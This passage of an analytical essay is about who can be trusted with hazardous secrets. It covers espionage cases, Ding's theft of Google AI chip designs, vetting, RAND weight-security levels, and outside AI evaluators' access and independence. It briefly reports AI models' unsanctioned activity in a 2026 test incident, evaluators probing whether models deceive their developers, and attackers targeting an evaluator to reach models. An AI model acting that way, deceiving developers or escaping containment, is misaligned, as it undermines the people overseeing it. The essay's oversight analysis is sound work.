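Those few can still do enormous harm. Herbig describes how Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, then told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He joined the US State Department and obtained a Top Secret clearance, and the couple spied for 30 years. Ana Montes trained in Cuba in 1985, where she practiced taking polygraph tests, before she became the US Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba. She reported to the Cubans for about 17 years. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union atomic secrets, was also a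 committed communist before Britain cleared him. The first check may be the best chance to stop people like these, but they have prepared for it.

Such cases may be rare partly because the first check works. Anyone intending to spy whom it turns away or deters from applying never appears in a database of spies. The 2002 edition can therefore show that most of the spies who got in changed later, but not how many more would have got in without the check.

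The CIA has published a model that explains why loyal employees turn to espionage through three elements: weaknesses of personality, a crisis in the person's life, and an opportunity to sell or give away secrets safely. Heuer, in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, adds that the person has to overcome moral scruples, loyalty and the fear of getting caught. He calculated that about 75 per cent of the Americans with security clearances who were arrested for espionage over some 20 years had volunteered to a foreign intelligence service, or had joined a friend who had.

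Stress is so common that it makes a poor predictor. In the 2002 data, 27 per cent of spies had recently gone through an upheaval such as a divorce, a bereavement or a new love affair, and 80 per cent had shown some behaviour listed as a concern in the clearance guidelines. But the researchers had no matching figures for loyal staff. If 20 per cent of loyal staff also showed such behaviour, screening for it in the council's imaginary workforce would flag 8 spies and 1,998 innocent people, slightly worse than the polygraph.

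Warning signs are more useful if the response to them is mild. Another PERSEREC study examined 83 cases in which people took information or other resources out of the Defense Department. It found no demographic profile but did find common behaviour beforehand that gave managers a chance to help. Offering debt advice to 2,000 people to reach eight potential spies may be reasonable, because the other 1,992 lose nothing and some will benefit. Withdrawing access from all 2,000 would be much harder to justify.

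Herbig's data also show two limits that better vetting of employees can't remove. Of the 62 offenders who had no clearance when they began, 21 had an accomplice with access, often a spouse or friend. Another ten relied on secrets they remembered from earlier jobs. An AI company has the same problem when a researcher leaves, because closing her account doesn't erase her memory of how the model was trained.

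### What the laboratory missed about Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a security clearance who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. A federal judge then authorised a group of experts to study his mental health and look for lessons. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) describes their 285-page report, which drew on investigators' files and psychiatric records that the court had unsealed.

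The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel found warnings about Ivins in several places. He had shown signs of instability for decades, left his mental illness off medical forms, and behaved in troubling ways that officials did not follow up, according to The Washington Times (2011). The people who had treated him knew much more. The panel concluded that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record" and that laboratory personnel could have obtained it if they had pursued it, Good Morning America reported.

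Ivins concealed his history, but clinicians had recorded it, and officials who had seen some of his behaviour could have asked for the records. Many people around him knew him as a cheerful juggler who played the organ in church. The forms relied on his honesty, and the medical records were useful only if somebody had a reason to request them. An honest answer on a form would have provided that reason. His troubling behaviour might have too, if one person had been responsible for checking it against the records.

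Ivins's guilt remains in dispute. The panel found the FBI's case persuasive, as the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reported, but no court tested it. A separate National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusion but "not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). Several members of Congress, including a senator who had been a target, doubted that Ivins acted alone. The panel was also not entirely detached from the investigation, because its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had worked with the FBI as a conflict resolution specialist since 1996, according to the University of Virginia (2023).

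The finding about vetting doesn't depend on his guilt. If the panel read the records correctly, the laboratory gave a man access to anthrax without learning things that should have ruled him out under its own standards. But those records look more decisive in hindsight than they would have at the time. No member of the panel believed a bioterrorist profile exists, and a laboratory that dismissed everyone with a psychiatric history would lose many harmless people. The case better supports making one person responsible for following up on worrying behaviour and gaps in the forms.

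### AI company staff

Employees of an AI company receive its most dangerous material before any outsider does. Some can access the model weights, and others know about unpatched flaws or have used versions of a model without its safeguards. Yet AI companies publish little about how they vet their staff. An ordinary employer can verify someone's identity, qualifications and past jobs, check for criminal convictions and speak to referees, but it can't search intelligence files.

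Government clearances fill this gap only partly, because they cover government secrets. Staff who work on classified contracts need them, but an engineer who handles a commercial model's weights usually doesn't, however dangerous the model is. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to speed up clearances for people in the AI industry, so that companies and intelligence agencies could work together more easily. Faster clearances would help a company's security team learn about threats, but wouldn't by themselves mean that the government had vetted everyone with access to the weights.

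Even if it did, the PERSEREC findings suggest that a check at hiring would miss people who change later. Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 stated that the security standard the company then applied to its strongest models did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders.

The best-documented case of an insider taking AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. His work gave him access to confidential designs for the chips, software and networks in its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that he began copying files to a personal account in May 2022, according to the indictment, and that by about June he was discussing a senior job with a Chinese start-up. He founded his own company in China the following year. The prosecution's account therefore begins almost three years after Google hired him, and a check in 2019 could hardly have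 found evidence of plans he may not yet have had. (Ding is a Chinese national, which raises the separate question of whether nationality should count.)

Checks during his employment had a better chance of catching him, but he evaded them. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he didn't tell Google about either Chinese company. While he was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his Google badge several times to make him appear to be in the office. The badge system recorded where his card was, and he had declared no outside interests that would have prompted Google to look more closely.

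Ding took more than 500 confidential files by one count and about 14,000 pages by another. His lawyers argued that many of the documents were available to a large number of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence, but if the claim was true, it points to a weakness in Google's security. Anyone with access might change after being hired, so limiting access more strictly to people who needed the files would have reduced the risk without requiring Google to predict who would change.

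In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August a judge threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison less one day. The recommended maximum was six months, which the judge considered too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

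MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The case makes it harder to rely on fear of punishment, which Heuer counts among the main restraints on insiders. Bishop, who gave away military secrets, received more than seven years. An AI company's secrets may be just as dangerous, but the law treated those in Ding's case as stolen commercial property.

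### What vetting costs

An investigation for a top-level clearance commonly takes months, and in the 1990s staff cuts and trouble with a new computer system left the Defense Department with a huge backlog. Delay is especially harmful when a developer is sharing a model that finds software flaws, because it shortens the defenders' head start. Using light checks for the first weeks of limited access, then deeper ones before wider access, would recover some of that time but add some early risk.

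False positives can deprive an organisation of skilled staff. If an AI company with 1,000 loyal employees used the National Research Council's sensitive polygraph setting, it would flag about 160 of them. Dismissing them all would severely damage the company, while investigating each one would occupy its security team for months and leave innocent people under suspicion. The council also warned that skilled staff might leave, or never apply, for fear of a false result. The test may also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. The council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the same bodily responses as liars.

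Vetting can also give staff a reason to hide the problems it is meant to reveal. Thomas Cavanagh was an engineer at Northrop, an American defence company, with access to documents on stealth aircraft. He fell into debt after his marriage failed, and in 1984 he feared that his upcoming five-yearly reinvestigation would uncover the debts and that he would lose his clearance and then his job. To avoid this, he tried to sell documents to the Soviet Union, but the FBI intercepted him and he received two life sentences. Continuous vetting might have caught the debts sooner, but it would also have given him a reason to panic sooner, unless he believed that his employer would help.

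The same fear discourages people from seeking treatment. US guidelines now forbid adjudicators from holding mental health counselling alone against someone, but the rule can change employees' behaviour only if they trust it. The 2002 PERSEREC study found that distrust of confidentiality had weakened the government's own assistance programmes. Colleagues are also reluctant to report each other. A poll from the period found Americans evenly split between reporting a co-worker's security violation at once and talking to the person first.

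Sometimes an employee asks for help, but the employer cannot spare them. In 1983 Jeffrey Carney, an unhappy US Air Force sergeant in Berlin, asked his supervisors to take away his clearance because he no longer wanted access to classified information. He would have been hard to replace, so they sent him to counselling and left his access in place. He then began crossing into East Berlin and supplied East German intelligence with secrets for years. An AI company could make such requests easier to grant by training a second person for every sensitive job and letting staff give up access temporarily without losing pay.

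## What makes an institution a safe recipient?

A developer that gives the flaw-finding model to the pump maker cannot interview every engineer who will use it. The pump maker hires those engineers, runs their computers and decides which contractors can log in. The developer has to trust the company to do this well, and to keep doing it after the person who signed the agreement has left.

An institution has some advantages over a lone researcher, because it can pay for a security team and has a reputation to lose. But it also has more people who could leak the material, and its owners could sell the company to someone the developer would have refused. A developer can ask for evidence on eight points.

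| What the sharer needs to know | Evidence to ask for | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a legitimate need? | A description of the task, confirmed by a customer or regulator | A smaller disclosure that would do as well |
| Can it keep the material secure? | An independent audit and the results of test attacks | Computers outside the audit's scope |
| Does it vet its staff? | Its hiring checks and a list of everyone who will have access | People who change after they are hired |
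| Does it control its subcontractors? | A list of outside firms that will handle the material, with their contracts | The subcontractors' own suppliers |
| Could a law force it to disclose? | Legal advice for each country where it works or stores data | Secret orders and future laws |
| Does it have conflicts of interest? | Its owners, funders, main customers and work for rivals | Jobs and deals that its staff hope for later |
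| Will it report incidents? | A deadline in the contract and a record of past incidents | Incidents it never notices |
| Will it accept audits? | A right to inspect, with loss of access if it refuses | Anything it hides before the inspector arrives |

Much of this evidence comes from the applicant, so the sharer has to look closely at what each document covers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes enough about its safeguards to serve as an example. Its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) contains an independent auditor's examination of its evaluation platform. SOC 2 is a common American format for reporting on a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. A sharer therefore learns little from METR's report about how reliably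 the controls worked afterwards. A report on one platform also doesn't cover a server that a researcher sets up elsewhere. A thief found a METR access key on such a server in March 2026.

A sharer can learn more about an institution's daily habits from its internal rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. New staff go through background and reference checks, then practise deflecting awkward questions in a mock interview. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry shown on a meeting room's display. Even a truthful "we don't have access to that model" can leak information, because when a colleague later declines to say the same, listeners can infer that METR does have access.

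Even an institution with good internal rules may expose information through a subcontractor or be legally required to disclose it. If the pump maker sends its code to an outside testing firm, the developer may have no contract with that firm and no way to inspect it. The developer can require the pump maker to impose the same terms on anyone it hires, and to ask permission before adding a new supplier. But a contract can't override the law. Since September 2021, for example, Chinese rules have required companies that sell network products to report flaws in them to a government ministry within two days. A contract can usually only require the recipient to warn the sharer about a legal demand, where the law allows a warning.

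Quick incident reports matter because the sharer may be able to close an account or repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. AISI contained unsanctioned activity by AI models within about an hour of detecting it on 28 July 2026, but OpenAI (2026) says it heard about its own model's part on 3 August. OpenAI then promised to review what it expects of outside testers, including how they isolate tests, handle passwords, report incidents to it and decide when to stop. An institution that has never reported an incident may be very secure or may not be looking for incidents, so a candid account of a small failure can be better evidence of safety than having no reports at all.

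Signalling theory suggests that willingness to be audited is a fairly good sign, because an audit harms an impostor far more than a legitimate institution. A real pump maker loses a day's work when an inspector visits its factory, while an impostor with no factory is exposed. But an impostor can easily promise to accept audits, so the promise is weak evidence until someone carries one out.

### How two laws turn the criteria into rules

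The US Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins, exists partly because of an order from a fake laboratory. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, used the laboratory's letterhead to order plague bacteria from a culture collection in Maryland. The collection sent them, but its staff became suspicious when he called to complain about slow delivery. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud because no law stopped him from owning the bacteria. Congress introduced controls on shipments the following year, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended them to everyone who holds the listed agents.

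An institution now has to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, which run the program together. The institution lists the agents it wants, the work it plans and the rooms it will use, and names an official responsible for compliance. Government inspectors visit before they approve the registration, which lasts for up to three years.

The FBI separately checks each person who will have access against criminal, immigration and other government databases. The law excludes whole categories of people, such as anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. Security clearance adjudicators can weigh an old conviction against 20 good years, but these exclusions mostly leave no room for judgment, which makes the decisions consistent and quick. Like continuous vetting, though, the check misses unrecorded problems. Since 2012,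 institutions that hold the most dangerous agents have therefore had to assess each person's suitability themselves and keep monitoring it, which is closer to what was needed in the Ivins case.

The rule on transfers is the best protection against another case like Harris's. Before one laboratory sends an agent to another, it must get the program's approval, and officials check that the receiving laboratory is registered for that agent, so the sender no longer has to decide whether a letterhead is real.

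Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act uses similar criteria to decide which researchers can access internal data from very large online platforms. These "vetted researchers" use the data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. Sharing it poses different dangers, mainly to users' privacy and the platforms' trade secrets. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they can keep the data secure, request no more than the research needs, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

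A national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator, in the country where the platform has its EU base, chooses the researchers rather than the platform. For many of the largest platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator. A platform has 15 days to object that it lacks the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information. It then has to propose another way to meet the request, and the coordinator rules on the proposal. The coordinator can also withdraw a researcher's status.

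Inspectors for the pathogen program walk through the building. Article 40 relies much more on applicants' own statements, which may be reasonable when the harm is smaller. Applicants must disclose their funding because a researcher paid by a company could publish misleading results, while the pathogen program is mostly meant to prevent theft and misuse. The lone researcher from the earlier example would not qualify under Article 40, no matter how good her work was, because she doesn't belong to a research organisation.

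### Institutions that did not exist

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested whether a fake company could buy radioactive material. In its 2007 test, investigators invented two companies and applied for licences to buy industrial devices containing it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed one company within 28 days, without visiting it. The investigators altered the licence to remove the quantity limit, and two suppliers agreed to sell them enough devices to reach an amount that international guidelines class as dangerous. The investigators withdrew the other application when a state regulator said it would visit the company's premises first.

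For a test reported in 2016, GAO invented three companies and rented empty premises for inspectors to see. Regulators scrutinised the applications and stopped two of them, but an inspector visited the third company's site and still granted it a licence. The investigators used the licence to get one supplier to agree to a sale, then altered it and got a second supplier to agree. Together, the two purchases would have reached a higher danger class than the licence allowed.

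GAO avoided the regulators in the test it reported in 2022. Its investigators forged licences for shell companies and showed copies to two suppliers, which accepted payment and shipped the material. The investigators refused the deliveries and had the material returned.

A site visit would have exposed the company that got a licence in 2007, but one of the three companies in 2016 passed a visit. Asking the regulator whether it had issued the licence on those terms was a more reliable check, and would have exposed the altered and forged copies in all three tests. Suppliers already had to do this for larger quantities, and in 2022 GAO urged the NRC to require it for smaller ones too. Only a better inspection could have stopped the first purchase in 2016, because the licence used for it was genuine.

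These tests involved too few attempts to show how often impostors succeed, but they show why a developer should care about applicants that others have rejected. If an impostor had a one-in-three chance of approval from each of three developers, and each decided independently, its chance of getting at least one approval would be 1 − (2/3)^3, or about 70 per cent. Developers could reduce that chance by telling each other about false applications.

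A test of DNA suppliers had a much higher success rate. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had ordered, with the FBI's approval, disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. They placed the orders on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory experiments, and 36 of the companies shipped the fragments.

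The industry replied that the fragments were legal to sell and that the buyer was a genuine biosecurity organisation. This is a reasonable objection to part of the result, because the headline figure doesn't separate suppliers that noticed nothing from any that recognised the sequence, looked up the customer and decided it had a legitimate interest. But the buyer had no laboratory, and so no obvious use for the fragments. Suppliers could have discovered this by asking where the work would take place and who was responsible for biological safety there. They could also have compared orders with each other, since an order that looks harmless alone can look suspicious beside 37 others.

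A developer could use the same methods to catch a fake pump maker. It could ask the medical device regulator whether the company has approval to sell the pumps it describes, then call a hospital that uses them, using a phone number that didn't come from the applicant. It could also ask the auditor whether the security certificate is genuine. These checks might take a day or two. They would not expose a real pump maker with a dishonest owner, so the developer also has to ask about ownership and conflicts of interest.

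### Security levels for model weights

An institution that receives model weights needs protection against far more capable thieves than one that receives a few test results. Much of the current vocabulary for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The report identifies 38 ways to attack the security of weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

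| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
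| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

These levels give a sharer a specific way to challenge an institution's claim to have "strong security". A ministry that says it meets level 3 should be able to explain what would happen if ten professionals spent several months trying to get in. RAND's researchers thought developers could not reach level 5 without help from national security agencies. The levels are still expert judgments, because there are hardly any known thefts of valuable weights to test them against.

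Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels in its own safety framework, with higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic has its own standards. Its May 2025 standard leaves out some insiders, who fall partly under RAND's level 3. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to name the attackers they intend to stop, rather than prescribing a numbered level. Those attackers must include insiders, as well as outside attackers who don't work for a state. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for violating those frameworks.

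However, published frameworks are weak evidence about a recipient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study assessed only the documents, and a company might do more or less than it writes down, so a sharer should ask to see the controls working.

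The levels also apply to every copy of the weights. If a developer keeps its weights at level 4 and gives them to a government laboratory that reaches only level 2, a thief will target the laboratory. The recipient needs less security for hosted access, because a thief who breaks in can steal past answers and the use of an account but not the model. METR (2026) similarly puts passwords for public models in a less sensitive class than passwords for unreleased models or models without their normal safeguards. It puts inside information about how a developer builds its models, or when it plans to release them, in the most sensitive class.

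### Evaluators need the most sensitive access

Outside evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a bank, and whether it might deceive its developer. Refusals may hide what a model can do, so evaluators often need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, which is also the version a criminal would most want. Evaluators may also learn which tricks defeat the developer's safeguards, and they often work for several rival developers. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, found that few organisations could carry out assessments that were rigorous, secure and suited to their purpose.

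*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common way to describe what evaluators get. The scheme separates access to the model, information about the model and the time available, then combines them into three levels.

| Access level | What evaluators can do | What a leak or misuse could involve |
|---|---|---|
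| AL1 | Question the model, including a version that doesn't refuse, and read its reasoning; see basic information about its training and safeguards | Using that version for an attack; exposing weak points in the safeguards |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Working out parts of the model's design; exposing ways around its safeguards |
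| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings, and see full internal test reports | Reconstructing parts of the model, possibly including weights |

The case for deeper access is that shallow tests can miss a dangerous ability, and a developer may then release the model believing it is safe. Evaluators also need enough time for the same reason. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 working days even at AL1, following the EU code, but AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3 methods on a developer's closed model.

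They argue that AL2 is already practical and unlikely to create significant security risks if developers use ordinary protections such as expiring accounts, non-disclosure agreements and hosted access. Their evidence comes largely from other industries, where thieves may have less to gain. In May 2026 attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models began a sustained campaign against METR, probing its public systems and trying to trick its staff. METR found no evidence that they obtained sensitive data. The episode suggests that evaluators need better security as they get more access, though it doesn't refute the argument for AL2.

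In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Such evaluators can learn things that the three access levels barely cover, because they can talk to engineers, follow a training run as it happens and ask why the company ignored a warning.

Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access in October, including company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the top of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more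 and can publish without permission. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so Anthropic had some experience of how METR handled secrets before giving it more access.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture even from METR. It can also make METR remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but it can't block publication. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was deleted. This seems a sensible compromise, because it protects secrets without letting the developer hide a dispute.

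OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. They involve the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run. The blogger thezvi welcomes the projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, because they are brief, limit whom evaluators can talk to and don't examine whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

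Limiting access for the first few months lets a developer see how an evaluator behaves before sharing more, and Anthropic's tiers work on the same principle. This would be a more convincing reason to start with limited access if OpenAI had said what an evaluator must do to reach employee-level access.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them?

AI developers mostly set the criteria for outside evaluators and also decide who meets them. Anthropic says an evaluator of its most advanced models needs expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. These are good criteria, but the company applies them itself. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the individual members of assessment teams and can choose which employees they meet. (The magazine's parent company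 is suing OpenAI.) Anyone who shares secrets normally approves the people who will see them, but a developer could use the same power to keep out a careful critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had.

Conflicts of interest are especially awkward here because developers fear that evaluators will take their secrets to a rival, while the public has more reason to fear that evaluators will go easy on the developer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two precautions that the companies discussed with evaluators. Company employees would watch embedded teams at work, and anyone embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. Both would reduce leaks, but staff may speak less freely with a colleague in the room, and an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by offending it.

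Control over publication creates the same pressure. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published in June about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. After METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated a serious incident at OpenAI, they stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report, which is a conflict of interest even though it involves no payment.

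An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less. A written list of what staff may share with a named evaluator would protect the company's secrets and the employee.

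Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems not to meet that standard. Non-profits may use their own funding instead, but they can still depend on developers for free use of expensive models. For example, thieves used METR's stolen key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had donated. The Information, a technology news site, has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but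 an evaluator still has a conflict of interest if its client might one day buy it, and an audit of its computers wouldn't reveal that conflict.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison omits the most important fact about those examiners, that they work for the regulator and a bank can't replace one whose findings it dislikes. Article 40 comes closer to that model than either company's arrangement, because a public official decides which researchers qualify and rules on platforms' trade-secret claims.

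The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't create such an official. It commits the companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether their safety controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the agreement establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the agreement also has no formal means of enforcement.

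On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the companies, CNA reported. Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, an independent committee of its board should meet to review compliance, and the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. A company could make its auditor's approval more credible by publishing the contract, including who pays, what the auditor may not see and who can end the arrangement.

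## How can a hazardous research finding be shared with only a few people?

A developer can close an evaluator's account, but it can't take back a finding that someone has understood. Suppose a researcher at a small AI company accidentally discovers a change that makes training five times faster while studying how models store facts. If she publishes it, every developer benefits, including those who take the fewest precautions. If she tells nobody, no one can check her work, and a colleague may rediscover the method and publish it without seeing the danger. She would rather tell a few people, so she has to decide whom to tell, what they may do with the finding, and who can later release it.

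### A written policy for secrets

Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, wrote rules for sharing hazardous findings because its staff sometimes discover how to make AI more powerful while looking for ways to make it safer. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers discoveries only if they could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Faster training code is one example. The policy also covers the fact that the company is interested in a technique someone else has already published, because revealing that interest would draw attention to the technique.

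Each project has one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before the audience widens |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | To make it private: every project member and the company's "infohazard coordinator" |
| Private | Members of agreed groups, such as the staff of two organisations | To make it public: every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
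| Public | Anyone | Nobody, and the company assumes it can never undo the release |

The researcher with the faster training method would take it to the coordinator, who in 2022 was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. Anyone can ask for a project to start as a secret, and the coordinator has to justify refusing. She and the coordinator would list who already knew about the method and move her notes to a folder that only those people could open. If she then wanted to ask a colleague's opinion, she would first discuss doing so with the project leader and give everyone on the list a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection and can veto a choice that everyone else supports.

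These rules make it much easier to restrict a finding than to release one, which makes sense when a restriction can be undone but a release can't. Requiring every member's consent to publication also guards against the unilateralist's curse, although it lets the most cautious member block a release that would do good.

Conjecture justifies the short lists with the same arithmetic as the leak formula. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 74 per cent. The company's policy is therefore to share secrets only with people who need to know them, and to avoid revealing even how many secret projects exist.

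Much of the policy aims to prevent accidental leaks. It advises staff to discuss secrets aloud instead of in writing, and warns that online documents may preserve deleted text. It discourages staff from telling a romantic partner, since every colleague would then have to trust that partner too. If someone at a social event mentions an idea close to a secret project, the employee may listen but can't join in until the people on the list have been consulted, even if that means missing the only chance to discuss it. The policy also notes that secrecy is lonely and that stressed employees are more likely to talk. It suggests giving people some work they can discuss, or letting a trusted confidant know the outline of a project without the technical details.

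These precautions would do little against a spy and, according to the policy, aren't meant to. The coordinator is a particular weakness because he knows every secret. He also decides whether a leak was deliberate, in which case the leaker would be dismissed. If he is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession judges him, possibly with outside help.

According to the policy, trust between organisations rests mostly on the threat that anyone who leaks will permanently ruin their reputation. Conjecture thought that was enough in 2022 because the field was small. But the threat works only if people can trace the leak and the leaker still needs the field's good opinion. If 20 people know about the faster training method and it turns up in a competitor's model, each of them can plausibly deny responsibility. A researcher who takes it to a well-paid job at a company that cares little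 about secrecy may lose almost nothing. Conjecture's employees and interns also sign non-disclosure agreements, which give it a legal remedy against them, but the policy doesn't mention such agreements for outside collaborators.

The policy was still on the company's website in August 2026, but that doesn't show whether staff follow it. A revised version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), replaces most of the names in the chain of succession with job titles. It keeps the rule that outside judges must agree on what to publish, but drops the names of four AI safety researchers the company had considered for that role, so a reader can't tell whether the outside check exists.

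Conjecture published the policy partly so that others would copy it. It later said that many organisations had praised the idea but none had publicly committed to anything similar. Critics pointed out that Leahy had previously helped found EleutherAI, which did its research openly, and argued that someone who had moved so far towards secrecy could move back. An organisation that shares a secret under such a policy is therefore also trusting the recipient's leaders not to change the rules.

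### Keeping a secret you think is harmless

A reputation for discretion is least reliable when the recipient thinks the secret is harmless. AI safety researchers disagree widely about what makes AI dangerous, so the colleague who hears about the faster training method may think it is obvious or that faster progress is good. She might describe it in a blog post without feeling that she has betrayed anyone.

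Some researchers have proposed a norm against passing on what another researcher told you if they consider it hazardous, even if you think they are wrong. Nobody knows whose view of AI risk is correct. If everyone protects only the secrets they themselves consider hazardous, whoever is right will see their secrets leak or will stop telling anyone. A researcher who can't be sure that her own view is right has reason to avoid both outcomes.

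The norm needs an exception for anything you already knew or later discover for yourself. Without it, a stranger could tell you that birds are a dangerous secret, and you could never mention birds again. A refined version sets a time limit. If you would have worked out the faster training method within a week anyway, the person who told you can ask for only a week of silence.

If a recipient follows the clause, telling her something doesn't make her more likely to publish it, because she is allowed to publish only what she would have known anyway. Her deliberate choices therefore add almost nothing to *p*, the chance of a leak, although someone could still steal her notes.

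In practice, it is hard for researchers to know what they would have discovered alone. A hint about faster training may steer a researcher towards certain experiments, and she may come to believe she found the method herself. The norm also doesn't stop her from using the secret in her own work.

One critic feared that a duty to keep a hazardous finding secret on request would let any anxious bystander forbid discussion of someone else's research. Supporters answered that only the person who told you about the finding can impose the duty. The critic replied that this was just the ordinary rule against repeating what people tell you in confidence. The best answer is that people treat personal secrets and claims of danger differently. They accept that a friend's illness is the friend's business, but they feel free to judge a claim of danger themselves because it looks like a factual question.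 The New Zealand farmers who released the rabbit virus after the government refused to allow it presumably reasoned this way.

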